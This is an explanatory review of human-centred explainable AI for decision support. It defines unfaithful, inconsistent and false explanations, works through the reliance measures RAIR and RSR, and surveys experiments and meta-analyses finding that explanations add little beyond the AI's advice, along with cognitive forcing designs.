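# Human-centred explainable AI for decision support: the main techniques and what they assume about explanations

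## How an AI-assisted decision is made and measured

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of AI research that develops ways to explain an AI system's outputs, such as why a bank's software turned down a loan. Much of this work concerns decision support, in which the AI advises and a person decides. Because the advice is sometimes wrong, designers add explanations, hoping they will help the person tell good advice from bad.

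In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024) asked 136 people to identify birds in photos before and after seeing an AI's answer. For example, a participant might answer "Nashville Warbler" for a photo of a small yellow bird, then see the AI's answer, "Magnolia Warbler", with text listing a yellow belly, black stripes on the breast and a grey head. She then looks at the photo again and keeps or changes her answer. Hobbyists and conservationists use AI for the same task through apps such as Merlin and iNaturalist, and radiologists do comparable visual work when they read chest X-rays with AI support.

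When a system identifies a bird as a "Magnolia Warbler", that identification is its advice. The text beneath it is the explanation, a term for anything a system shows to account for its advice. Either can be wrong while the other is right, but Morrison and colleagues point out that earlier studies looked mainly at what happens when the advice is wrong.

### Kinds of explanation

Most experiments on decision support use one of these:

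- Feature highlighting marks the parts of the input that counted most towards the output. Methods such as LIME and SHAP give each pixel or word a score for its contribution, and the interface usually displays the scores as a heatmap. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, count this among the most common kinds.
- Similar examples are past cases that the system treats as most like the present one. The birder might see three photos from the collection that developers used to train the model.
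- Counterfactuals describe a change to the input that would have changed the output. A rejected loan applicant might learn that the bank would have approved the loan had her income been above $3,000, an example from Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*.
- Text gives reasons in ordinary language, as in the list of the warbler's markings.

In many systems, a second algorithm produces the explanation after the model has produced its answer, so the explanation can have errors of its own. Martens and colleagues give an example in which approximate SHAP is run twice on the same loan decision, with different random starting points, and produces two different sets of "important" features.

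Computer scientists can score a heatmap without users by blanking out the highlighted pixels and checking whether the model's output changes. If it does, the model probably relies on something in those pixels. The test doesn't measure whether the heatmap helps the birder. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 articles on user studies, traces the human-centred approach to this gap. It reports that early XAI research gave people little part in evaluation, and that users often could not understand or use the resulting explanations.

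In human-centred explainable AI, researchers design and test explanations around what people need, notice and do, as well as around the model. Designers therefore consider who will read an explanation, when they will read it and how it is laid out. A SHAP chart that helps a developer find a bug may be useless to a loan applicant, who would learn more from being told that another $200 of income would have been enough for approval. An explanation succeeds only if it improves somebody's decisions, or at least their understanding, and researchers can find out whether it does only by watching people use it.

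### Three ways an explanation can be wrong

An explanation can be unfaithful to the model, inconsistent with the advice, or false about the world. Each of these problems can occur without the other two.

Suppose an AI correctly identifies the bird in a photo as a Magnolia Warbler, and the accompanying explanation lists the yellow belly, black stripes and grey head. The bird has all of these markings, and they all support the answer. But the model may have relied on the spruce branch behind the bird, because most of its training photos of Magnolia Warblers had one. In that case the explanation is unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect what drove the model's output. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) notes more generally that an objectively correct explanation need not be faithful, since the model may have reached the same conclusion in another way.

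The birder cannot detect this fault by studying the photo more closely. She would have to know what went on inside the model, and Baer and colleagues note that users cannot verify this in practice. The problem is especially awkward with text explanations. A separate text generator trained on explanations that people wrote learns to produce convincing reasons, but they may not be the model's. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls this convincing quality plausibility and suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge takes it for the real basis of a prediction about reoffending. Language models that explain their own answers do somewhat better. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that such explanations help to predict a model's behaviour on average, though some were so misleading that every predictor in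 the test got it wrong.

An explanation is inconsistent with the advice when its content does not support the AI's answer. In one case from the bird study, the AI identified a photo of a Tennessee Warbler as an "Orange-crowned Warbler", but the three similar photos beside that answer were all of Tennessee Warblers. The photos were not false, since they showed the right species, and they may even have been faithful, because the software chose them by comparing the image features that the model itself uses. A skilled birder could have taken the mismatch as a warning, but only by recognising the species herself, since the photos had no labels.

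An explanation can be false about the world but still faithful and consistent. In the birder example from the start, the bird might be a Nashville Warbler, which has a yellow belly and a grey head but no stripes, with thin shadows from twigs across its breast. If the model detected the shadows as stripes, an explanation that cites stripes is faithful. It is also consistent, because stripes are a good reason to answer "Magnolia Warbler". But it is false, and this time the birder could catch the error because the evidence is in the photo.

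Martens and colleagues use credit decisions to draw a related distinction. A faithful explanation answers "Why did the system deny me credit?" because that question is about the system. If the model is mistaken, though, even a perfectly faithful explanation will give the wrong answer to "Why am I not creditworthy?", which is about the applicant.

Researchers use these terms in different ways. Baer and colleagues use an explanation's "correctness" to mean its faithfulness. Morrison and colleagues call an explanation "incorrect" when it does not match the species that the AI named. A text fails if any part of it departs from a field guide's description of that species, and a set of three photos fails if at least two show other species. This mainly tests whether the explanation is consistent with the advice, although inconsistent explanations are often also false. For example, one of their texts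 said that the Cerulean Warbler has a grey head. It does not, so the text was false and could not support the AI's answer.

### Right and wrong advice, right and wrong explanations

The advice and the explanation can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. The table uses the bird study's definition, in which an explanation is "right" if it matches the species the AI named.

| | Right explanation | Wrong explanation |
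|---|---|---|
| Right advice | The AI correctly answers "Magnolia Warbler", and the text lists that species' markings. | The AI correctly answers "Nashville Warbler", but the similar photos show a Painted Bunting, a Yellow-breasted Chat and an American Redstart. |
| Wrong advice | The AI answers "Magnolia Warbler" for a Nashville Warbler, and the text lists the markings of a Magnolia Warbler. | The AI answers "Orange-crowned Warbler" for a Tennessee Warbler, and the similar photos show Tennessee Warblers. |

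In the bottom left cell, the explanation counts as right even though it makes a good case for the wrong bird. A birder who judges advice by how well its explanation fits will accept the mistake. In the top right cell, judging the same way would lead her to reject a correct answer. This method works only when the advice and the explanation are both right or both wrong.

An experiment that varies only the advice compares the top row with the bottom row and combines the columns. If its explanations happen to fit the advice nearly every time, the results apply only to the left-hand column. Few researchers have separated the columns. Baer and colleagues reviewed work on how an explanation's correctness affects people's understanding and found three studies that had manipulated correctness directly, including the bird study.

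### Measuring reliance

Asking people whether they trust an AI is a poor substitute for observing what they do with its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' answers to a trust questionnaire correlated only moderately with how often they followed the AI (r = 0.425), leaving about four fifths of the variation in their behaviour unexplained. Researchers therefore measure reliance, which is what a person does with the advice. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance is following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, case by case.

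The final answer alone does not reveal which of these has happened. If the birder's final answer is the AI's, the AI may have changed her mind, or she may have thought so from the start. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, borrowed a remedy from older research on human advisers: the person answers, sees the advice, and answers again. They then set aside the cases in which the first answer and the advice were both right or both wrong. If the advice only confirms what someone already thinks, nobody can say whether she relied on it or on herself. (With two options to choose from, "both wrong" always means the same answer. With 200 bird species, the birder and the AI can be wrong in different ways, and the measures leave those cases out too.)

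Two ratios cover the remaining cases. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) concerns right advice:

RAIR = cases in which the person switches to the right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

Relative self-reliance (RSR) concerns wrong advice:

RSR = cases in which the person keeps the right first answer ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

RAIR and RSR each run from 0 to 1. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025) interprets a low RAIR as underreliance and a low RSR as overreliance. Schemmer and colleagues treat a score of 1 on both as an ideal that they do not expect anyone to reach, partly because some AI errors are random and give the person nothing to detect.

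Describing someone's behaviour requires both ratios. A person who always accepts the AI's advice has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and a person who never accepts it has the reverse. A change to the interface can also raise one ratio and lower the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people whose explanations included similar examples had a higher RAIR than people who saw only highlighted features (by 0.3 to 32.9%, a 99% confidence interval), but a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation (by 1.0 to 24.6%, a 95% interval). The intervals are wide, but a single combined score could have hidden the lower RSR.

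*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations raised a pooled score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Participants overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They had become more willing to follow the AI, but there was no sign that they had become better at telling when it was right.

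### A worked example

The usual hope for decision support is complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone:

team accuracy > the higher of the person's accuracy and the AI's accuracy

An invented set of 100 cases shows how this depends on RAIR and RSR.

| First answer | Advice | Cases | What the person does | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
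| Wrong | Right | 40 | Switches in 28, keeps the wrong answer in 12 | 28 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | Holds firm in 9, switches in 11 | 9 |
| Right | Right | 30 | Keeps the answer | 30 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Stays wrong | 0 |

RAIR is 28 ÷ 40 = 0.70 and RSR is 9 ÷ 20 = 0.45. Alone, the person gets 20 + 30 = 50 cases right and the AI gets 40 + 30 = 70. Together they get 28 + 9 + 30 = 67. The advice helps the person get 17 more cases right, but there is no complementary performance, because accepting every recommendation would have got three more right. If the person had always known when to switch to the AI's answer, the team would have got 90 right.

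Schemmer and colleagues express the comparison with the AI as a condition. Write CA for the number of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice (40 here), and IA for the number with a right first answer and wrong advice (20 here). The team beats the AI only if

RSR × IA > (1 − RAIR) × CA

The left side counts the AI errors that the person avoids, and the right side counts the correct recommendations that she rejects. Here the counts are 9 and 12, which explains the three-point shortfall. If she had held firm in 13 of the 20 cases instead of 9, the team would have been ahead, at 71.

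The team must also beat the person, which the condition does not guarantee. It does so only when the gains from switching exceed the losses, that is, when RAIR × CA > (1 − RSR) × IA. In the example, the gains are 28 and the losses are 11. If the two groups are exchanged, so that CA is 20 and IA is 40, the same RAIR and RSR give a team score of 62, which is above the AI's 50 but below the person's 70.

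Complementary performance therefore depends on the mix of cases as well as on the person. With 30 cases in each group and nothing else changed, the person and the AI would each score 60 and the team would average 64.5, so the team would show complementary performance even though the person judged the advice no better. Experimenters often choose the mix themselves. Schemmer and colleagues had a model with 86% accuracy but selected cases so that it was right half the time, and the bird study also fixed the AI's accuracy at 50%. This gives experimenters enough wrong advice to study, but a team result from such an experiment may not carry over to an AI that is usually right.

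Definitions of overreliance vary too. An older method counts every wrong final answer given after wrong advice, whatever the person thought at first. In the example, that is 21 of the 30 cases with wrong advice, or 70%. Counting only switches from a right answer to a wrong one gives 11 of the 20 wrong-advice cases in which the person was right at first, or 55%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, of which ten used the older method, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a third. Figures for "overreliance" from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

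Twenty of those 22 studies had people answer before they saw the advice. Researchers need this first answer to calculate RAIR and RSR, but asking for it changes the task. People who have already worked through a case and committed to an answer may be better at resisting wrong advice, but they may also stick to their own wrong answers. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this second effect lowered RAIR in their experiment. When people see the advice straight away, researchers can at best estimate a first answer from the answers of people who worked without AI.

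## What earlier studies found about explanations and wrong advice

By 2020, several experiments had reported that people make better decisions when an AI explains its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked again at these results and noticed a pattern. The explanations had brought people closer to the AI's accuracy, but the AI would have done better still with no person involved. Three of the experiments they list had these accuracy figures:

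| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting a person's income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Predicting nutrition | 46% | 75% | 74% |

People who judged the hotel reviews without the AI did little better than chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time. Anything that makes people accept more of its advice will therefore raise their accuracy, whether or not it helps them notice the AI's mistakes.

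### An AI no more accurate than the people it advises

Bansal and colleagues therefore set up an experiment in which people would gain little by copying the AI. They chose tasks that need no special training: judging whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. In pilot tests, people working alone were right on 87% of the beer reviews, 85% of the book reviews and 67% of the LSAT questions. The researchers then used 50 reviews of each kind on which the AI was 84% accurate, and 20 LSAT questions on which it was 65% accurate. For the reviews, they paid an extra bonus to anyone who scored above 90%, a score nobody could reach by always agreeing with the AI.

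They recruited 1,626 crowd workers and ended up with about 100 in each condition. Some worked alone. The others saw the AI's advice in one of these forms:

- The advice came with a confidence score, such as 62.7%, and no explanation.
- The score came with an explanation of the AI's answer. For reviews, this meant highlighting the words that counted most towards it. For LSAT questions, it was a short written argument.
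- The score came with explanations of the AI's answer and of its second choice.
- In an "adaptive" version, people saw one explanation when the AI was confident and both when it was not.

The confidence score made this a harder test for explanations than a comparison with advice alone. Most models can produce such a score with little computation, and a low score often goes with a mistake, so an explanation is worth adding only if it gives people information that the score doesn't.

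None of the explanations made people measurably more accurate than seeing the AI's advice and confidence score alone. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's advice and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of its answer reached 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In all three tasks, the teams showed complementary performance, meaning they were more accurate than either the person or the AI alone, but this also happened without explanations.

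Although average accuracy did not change, explaining the AI's answer on beer reviews and LSAT questions made people more accurate when the advice was right and less accurate when it was wrong. They had become more likely to accept the advice in both cases. On book reviews, the same kind of explanation instead improved accuracy on wrong advice by 5%. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews easy to spot. Participants learned the correct answer after each item, so they could see the AI fail on easy reviews and start to discount its advice. In a sample of participants' own accounts, 30% of those who worked on book reviews said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those who answered LSAT questions.

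The adaptive version was meant to make people doubt the AI when it was likely to be wrong. It showed them the case for both answers on the half of the reviews where the AI was less confident. That half contained seven of the AI's eight errors in each set of 50 reviews, and people agreed with the AI less often there. But their accuracy did not rise significantly, which may be because the AI was right on the other 18 reviews in that half. A person who rejected all of its advice there would have lost 18 right answers to avoid seven wrong ones.

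Better-written explanations did not make people more accurate either. For the reviews, one of the researchers hand-picked a short, convincing phrase for each answer, and a separate group saw these phrases instead of the software's highlights. More of this group called the explanations useful (53% against 38% on beer reviews). Few people seem to have used explanations to check the AI. Of the roughly 330 participants in the explanation conditions whose accounts the researchers coded, 42% said they had used the explanations, but only 5% said they had used them to check the AI's reasoning. Others used the highlights to skim the text faster.

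### The pooled evidence

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) had reached a similar result with a simpler comparison of people with no AI, people with AI advice, and people with AI advice and an explanation. The advice tended to help, but the explanation added no specific benefit. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, then combined the results of nine articles and found no effect of explanations beyond that of the advice alone.

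The largest synthesis on this question is by Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. It covers 33 studies from 27 articles, all on tasks in which people choose between fixed options. Because some tasks are much harder than others, Haag could not simply average the gains in accuracy. Meta-analysts get round this problem with the standardised mean difference:

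standardised mean difference = (average score with explanations − average score without) ÷ standard deviation of individual scores

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, for example, it was 11.5 percentage points. With that spread, a standardised mean difference of 0.5 would be a gain of just under six percentage points. (Haag uses a version called Hedges' g, which corrects for small samples.)

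People who had both advice and explanations did much better than people who had no support, with a difference of 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76). This difference includes the effect of the advice as well as that of the explanations. Compared with people who had advice alone, the difference was 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16), or about one percentage point if scores varied as much as they did in the experiment above.

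Even that figure may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that a flaw such as unclear random assignment distorted its result. The average gain was 0.28 in the four high-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in the low-risk ones. Without the high-risk studies, the overall figure falls to 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15) and is no longer statistically significant.

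There is only slight evidence that the small average hides large gains in some settings and large losses in others. Five of the 68 comparisons accounted for most of the disagreement between results, and when Haag removed them, the average stayed at 0.10. The kind of explanation made no reliable difference. The average was 0.11 for feature highlighting, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but the ranges were so wide that the three could be equal. Haag's "advice alone" group mixes studies that showed a confidence score with studies that did not, so some explanations were compared with a weaker baseline than the one Bansal and colleagues used.

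*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to test whether people and AI do better together. People with AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23). For decisions between fixed options, the second figure was −0.27. Neither giving explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

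The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered far more. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who used an AI that was 73% accurate on two tasks. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's own 73%. This may be because people who know a task well also know when to trust their own answer.

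In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind that analysis and found that only ten had told participants whether their answers were right. With explanations but no such feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). With both, they tended to do better (0.30), although the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. Perhaps people need feedback to learn when an explanation is a sign that the AI is right. But none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could be responsible. In Bansal and colleagues' study, participants given feedback and explanations beat the AI, but so did those given feedback and only a confidence score.

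### More agreement without better judgement

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found that explanations made people more willing to follow advice but no better at spotting mistakes. It also shows how this can raise accuracy. Its 240 participants judged whether used-car prices were reasonable or too high. Each saw 16 listings with photographs, specifications and advice from a language model, GPT-5.1. The advice was right for 75% of the listings. Half the participants also saw a short written explanation. Separately, half saw the advice split by "modality", or type of input, with one verdict based on the photographs and another on the specifications, next to the overall verdict.

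| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72.1% | 36.3% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict with explanation | 71.8% | 40.0% | 63.9% |
| Overall and separate verdicts with explanations | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

Across both versions of the advice, explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice slightly less often when they saw explanations, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Participants saw the advice before answering, so these shares are not RAIR and RSR.

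With only two options, a little arithmetic connects these shares to overall accuracy. If p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, then

change in accuracy = p × (rise in following right advice) − (1 − p) × (rise in following wrong advice)

Explanations led people to follow right advice 4.7 percentage points more often and wrong advice 2.3 points more often. The AI was right 75% of the time, so these changes raise accuracy by 0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3, or about 2.9 points. Most of this gain comes from the AI being right three times as often as it was wrong. If people had simply accepted 4.7 points more of all advice, they would still have gained about 2.4 points. The experiment could not establish whether the effect on right advice was larger than the effect on wrong advice. All four groups scored below the 75% they would have reached by accepting every verdict.

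With separate verdicts, participants followed more right advice (74.7%, up from 69.8%) but caught fewer mistakes (35.8%, down from 41.9%). The researchers had expected the separate verdicts to help, because a buyer would have a reason to look more closely if the price seemed fair based on the photographs but not on the specifications. Overall accuracy rose by about two points, which was not statistically significant. If people had behaved the same way with an AI that was right only half the time, their accuracy would have dropped slightly.

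The whole change came from cars on which the two verdicts agreed. For those cars, showing the verdicts raised the share of right advice that participants followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, and cut the share of wrong advice they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. Showing verdicts that disagreed changed almost nothing. Participants seem to have taken agreement as a sign that the AI was right, but the researchers had chosen the listings so that it was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. The two verdicts also came from the same model, so they were less independent than they looked.

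### Relying on the AI in the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that lowering people's trust in an AI may not address the reason they accept wrong advice. A person may accept advice too often, or may accept it about as often as she should but in the wrong cases. The framework measures separately how much each mistake harms her decisions.

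It starts from the cases in which the person's own answer differs from the AI's. The "reliance level" is the share of these in which she goes with the AI. Four scores then put her performance in context:

- The baseline, R₀, is the score from always using the AI's answer or always using her own, whichever is better.
- The benchmark, R, is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case and both answers and makes the best possible choice between them.
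- The restricted benchmark, Rᵐ, is the best score possible for someone who accepts the AI's answer exactly as often as she does.
- B is the score she actually gets.

The difference between R and R₀ is the most that anyone could gain by combining the two answers. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for two kinds of loss:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)

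In the invented set of 100 cases from the worked example above, the person and the AI disagreed in 60. She switched to the AI's answer in 39 of those, a reliance level of 0.65. The ideal was 40 switches, so she relied on the AI almost as often as she should have. Always using the AI would give 70 right answers, perfect choices would give 90, and 39 well-chosen switches would give 89. She got 67. Her reliance loss is therefore 1 ÷ 20, or 0.05, and her discrimination loss is 22 ÷ 20, or 1.10. (It can exceed 1 because she did worse than the baseline of always using the AI.) Telling her to trust the AI less would not have fixed this, because she switched in 11 cases where she should have kept her own answer and kept her own answer in 12 where she should have switched.

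Guo and colleagues found much the same in the LSAT data from Bansal and colleagues. Participants accepted more advice than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their accuracy very little. Most of their loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions, and no kind of explanation significantly reduced either loss. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that overreliance was limiting their teams' performance. On this analysis, a general warning to be careful would have recovered little of the lost accuracy, but help in telling good advice from bad could have recovered a lot.

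For the main analysis, the researchers assumed an ideal decision-maker who knew in hindsight which answer was right on each question, so some of the discrimination loss may consist of errors that no real person could have avoided. They repeated the analysis with a stricter benchmark that grouped similar cases together, and reached the same conclusions.

They also reanalysed an experiment on fake hotel reviews that Lai and Tan published in 2019. The benchmark was barely above the baseline because the AI was so much better than the participants that their answers could add almost nothing. No explanation could therefore have produced much complementary performance. Telling participants how accurate the AI was helped them choose between its answers and their own better than showing them a heatmap did.

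### What an explanation could add

Some tasks leave an explanation little to contribute. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, begin with an ideal decision-maker who can see the whole case (X) and the advice (Y), and who knows how both relate to the truth. Suppose a program computes an explanation (Z) from nothing but the case and the advice. If R stands for the best expected score with the information in brackets, they prove that

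R(X, Y, Z) = R(X, Y)

An explanation adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who can see everything the AI saw, because it only repackages information that she already has and can use perfectly. For example, a heatmap over a photo of a warbler contains no evidence about the bird that is not in the photo. By the same reasoning, she gains nothing from the AI's advice either. Real people gain from advice because they miss things and do not know how every marking relates to every species. An explanation can still help them, but only by drawing attention to something they have overlooked or do not know how to use.

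Before they test an explanation, researchers can therefore measure how much useful information people fail to extract by themselves. People can already tell whether a beer or book review is positive, so their own answers contained nearly all the useful information in the explanations. The explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. The main explanation that did carry some extra information was the highlighting of the AI's own answer on book reviews. Bansal and colleagues also saw people do better on wrong advice in this condition.

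In the hotel reviews, people's own answers captured only about a fifth of the available information, and explanations raised accuracy by 7 to 10 points. Bansal and colleagues' null result on reviews is therefore weak evidence about harder tasks, where people have more to learn from an explanation. But the large gains on hotel reviews may overstate how much explanations help, since people could have got them just by agreeing with a much better AI.

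### What the explanations contained

Few experiments have varied whether the explanation itself is right. Looking at what participants saw when the advice was wrong helps show what the other experiments left untested.

In the review tasks, the software highlighted words that had pushed the model towards its answer. If the model wrongly called a book review positive, the software highlighted the praise. Bansal and colleagues describe a review that opened with praise and ended with criticism, where a reader could stop at the highlighted opening and miss the criticism. For the LSAT, they took the argument for each correct option from a preparation book and wrote an argument for each wrong option themselves, in the same style and at about the same length. Participants who received wrong advice therefore also received a carefully written argument for the wrong answer.

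These LSAT arguments were always consistent with the advice, or "matched" it in the terms of the bird study. They were never faithful, because people wrote them without reference to how the model had reached its answer. They were sound when the advice was right and unsound when it was wrong. The experiment therefore could not show what people do when right advice comes with a bad explanation, or when an explanation contradicts wrong advice.

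The used-car explanations had a similar bias. GPT-5.1 gave each verdict and its explanation in the same reply, so the explanation was written to support the verdict. The researchers' software then rejected any explanation that was too long, too short or contained forbidden words. An explanation of the overall verdict could not use wording that would reveal a conflict between the photographs and the specifications. This kept the experimental groups separate, but it also removed remarks that might have made a buyer suspicious. Three car experts judged whether each price was reasonable, but the checks on the explanations covered only their length and wording, not whether they were true of the car.

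The extra trust in wrong advice has at least two possible causes. People may have read the explanation and found it convincing, in which case a visibly bad explanation should reduce their trust. Or they may have taken the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI was competent, in which case its content would hardly matter. These causes call for different remedies, but an experiment cannot distinguish them if wrong advice always comes with a supporting explanation.

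In Lai and Tan's hotel review study, one group saw heatmaps that highlighted words at random, which made them unfaithful by design. According to Guo, Ustun and Hullman, these heatmaps still raised accuracy by 7 percentage points (95% interval 3 to 10), compared with 10 points (7 to 13) for real heatmaps. Participants also accepted more advice with random highlights than with none. This favours the second account, at least for people who can barely do the task themselves and have little basis for judging which words matter.

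Researchers rarely checked the explanations of right advice either. Before their main study, Bansal and colleagues asked human judges to compare several combinations of model and explanation method, and they used the one that consistently ranked highest. But the best method overall can still explain particular reviews poorly. One participant wrote that the AI "focuses on the wrong points at times". If some right advice came with poor highlights, the results for right advice mix good explanations with bad ones, and the good ones may have helped more than the average suggests.

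Haag considered the validity of explanations as a possible reason why results differed between the pooled studies, but could not test this because most of the studies had not reported validity or had varied it too little.

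## Making people think before they accept advice

In the hotel review experiment, even random heatmaps made people accept more advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, offer a reason for results like this. They draw on dual-process theory, a theory in psychology that people make most decisions with quick rules of thumb and only occasionally reason carefully, because careful reasoning is slow and tiring. They argue that instead of weighing up each explanation, people form a general opinion of how competent the AI is, based partly on the mere presence of explanations, and use that opinion to decide whether to follow its advice.

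If this is right, better explanations will achieve little until people pay attention to them. In cognitive forcing, designers try to get people to pay attention by changing the interface so that they have to think about a case before they can accept the advice.

### Whether people read explanations

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, accidentally found evidence of inattention. Participants predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out, saw advice that was right for 11 of them, and answered again. Most participants also saw which facts about the student had influenced the advice most, shown as highlights, a bar chart or text.

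To catch careless participants, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, telling readers to choose the wrong option. Of the people who saw that explanation, 87% missed the instruction. Across the whole study, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases.

Participants were still using the advice, though. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw it, and those who took under two seconds over the final answer did no worse than those who took longer. The hidden instruction was also in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, and people generally spent about half as long on the advice when the AI agreed with them. The failed test is therefore good evidence that people skip explanations of things they already believe, but weak evidence about what they do when the AI contradicts them.

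When the AI contradicted participants, they switched to its advice in 48% of cases where it was right and 34% where it was wrong, giving a relative AI reliance (RAIR) of 0.48 and a relative self-reliance (RSR) of 0.66. They spent longest on the text explanations and were also most likely to switch after reading them. Participants with no experience of AI switched after reading text in 76.7% of cases when the advice was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. These subgroups are small and the researchers did not formally test the difference, but there is little sign that the extra reading helped.

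Explanations can also draw attention away from the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) recorded where people looked while they used AI advice on shift plans. With explanations, a larger share of their attention went to the advice and a smaller share to the plan itself, although the total time they spent on each did not change reliably. People would need to check the plan to find out whether the advice was wrong, but the researchers suggest that they felt less need to do so when they had explanations.

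People may not want explanations. Beretta and Rinzivillo argue in *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) that people look for information when they expect it to help them act, make them feel better or improve their understanding. Someone who believes the AI is usually right expects little from an explanation on any of these counts. Someone using an AI to plan their finances may skip its list of limitations because reading it would be upsetting. This is a position paper with no new data, but it raises a difficulty for cognitive forcing, which can show people an explanation without giving them a reason to care about it.

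### Answering first, waiting and asking

Doctors used cognitive forcing long before AI researchers did. Examples include checklists, a pause before settling on a diagnosis, and a requirement to rule out an alternative. Buçinca and colleagues adapted the idea in three designs:

- In the "update" design, people answer without help, then see the advice and explanation and can change their answer. Someone who has already committed to an answer may be curious about why the AI disagrees. She also avoids anchoring, in which the AI's answer becomes the starting point for her own thinking.
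- In the "wait" design, a message tells people for 30 seconds that the AI is processing the image. Meanwhile they can form their own idea of the answer and later check the explanation against it.
- In the "on demand" design, people see the advice and explanation only if they click a button. The researchers expected people to take more interest in an explanation they had asked for.

All three designs used the same advice and explanations, so they differed only in when and how people got them.

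### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested the designs by showing participants a photo of a meal and asking them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour but low in carbohydrates. Participants chose the ingredient to remove and then its replacement from separate lists of about ten options each. Someone guessing would remove the right ingredient 10% of the time and get both choices right 1% of the time.

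A simulated AI correctly advised what to remove for 75% of the meals. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and four possible replacements, with the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity for each replacement. Two "simple explanation" designs showed the advice and explanation immediately, and one of them also showed a confidence score when the AI was unsure. Another group worked without AI.

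The researchers recruited 260 people online and analysed the results of 199. They excluded 49 who repeatedly removed ingredients that were not on the plate, and 12 who saw only designs that the paper does not cover. Each participant used two designs, with 12 scored meals in each, and the AI was wrong about three of the 12.

| | No AI | Simple explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
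| Removed the right ingredient, wrong advice | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the ingredient that the AI wrongly named | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made the best choice in both steps, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Made the best choice in both steps, wrong advice | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When people chose which ingredient to remove, forcing them to think first reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%, and they found the right ingredient more than three times as often when the advice was wrong. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. With both steps counted together, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

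When the AI's advice was wrong, people with forcing still removed the right ingredient only 27% of the time, compared with 49% for people who had no AI. Over all the meals, forcing was no better than simple explanations, and both groups scored well below the 75% they could have reached by always removing the ingredient the AI named.

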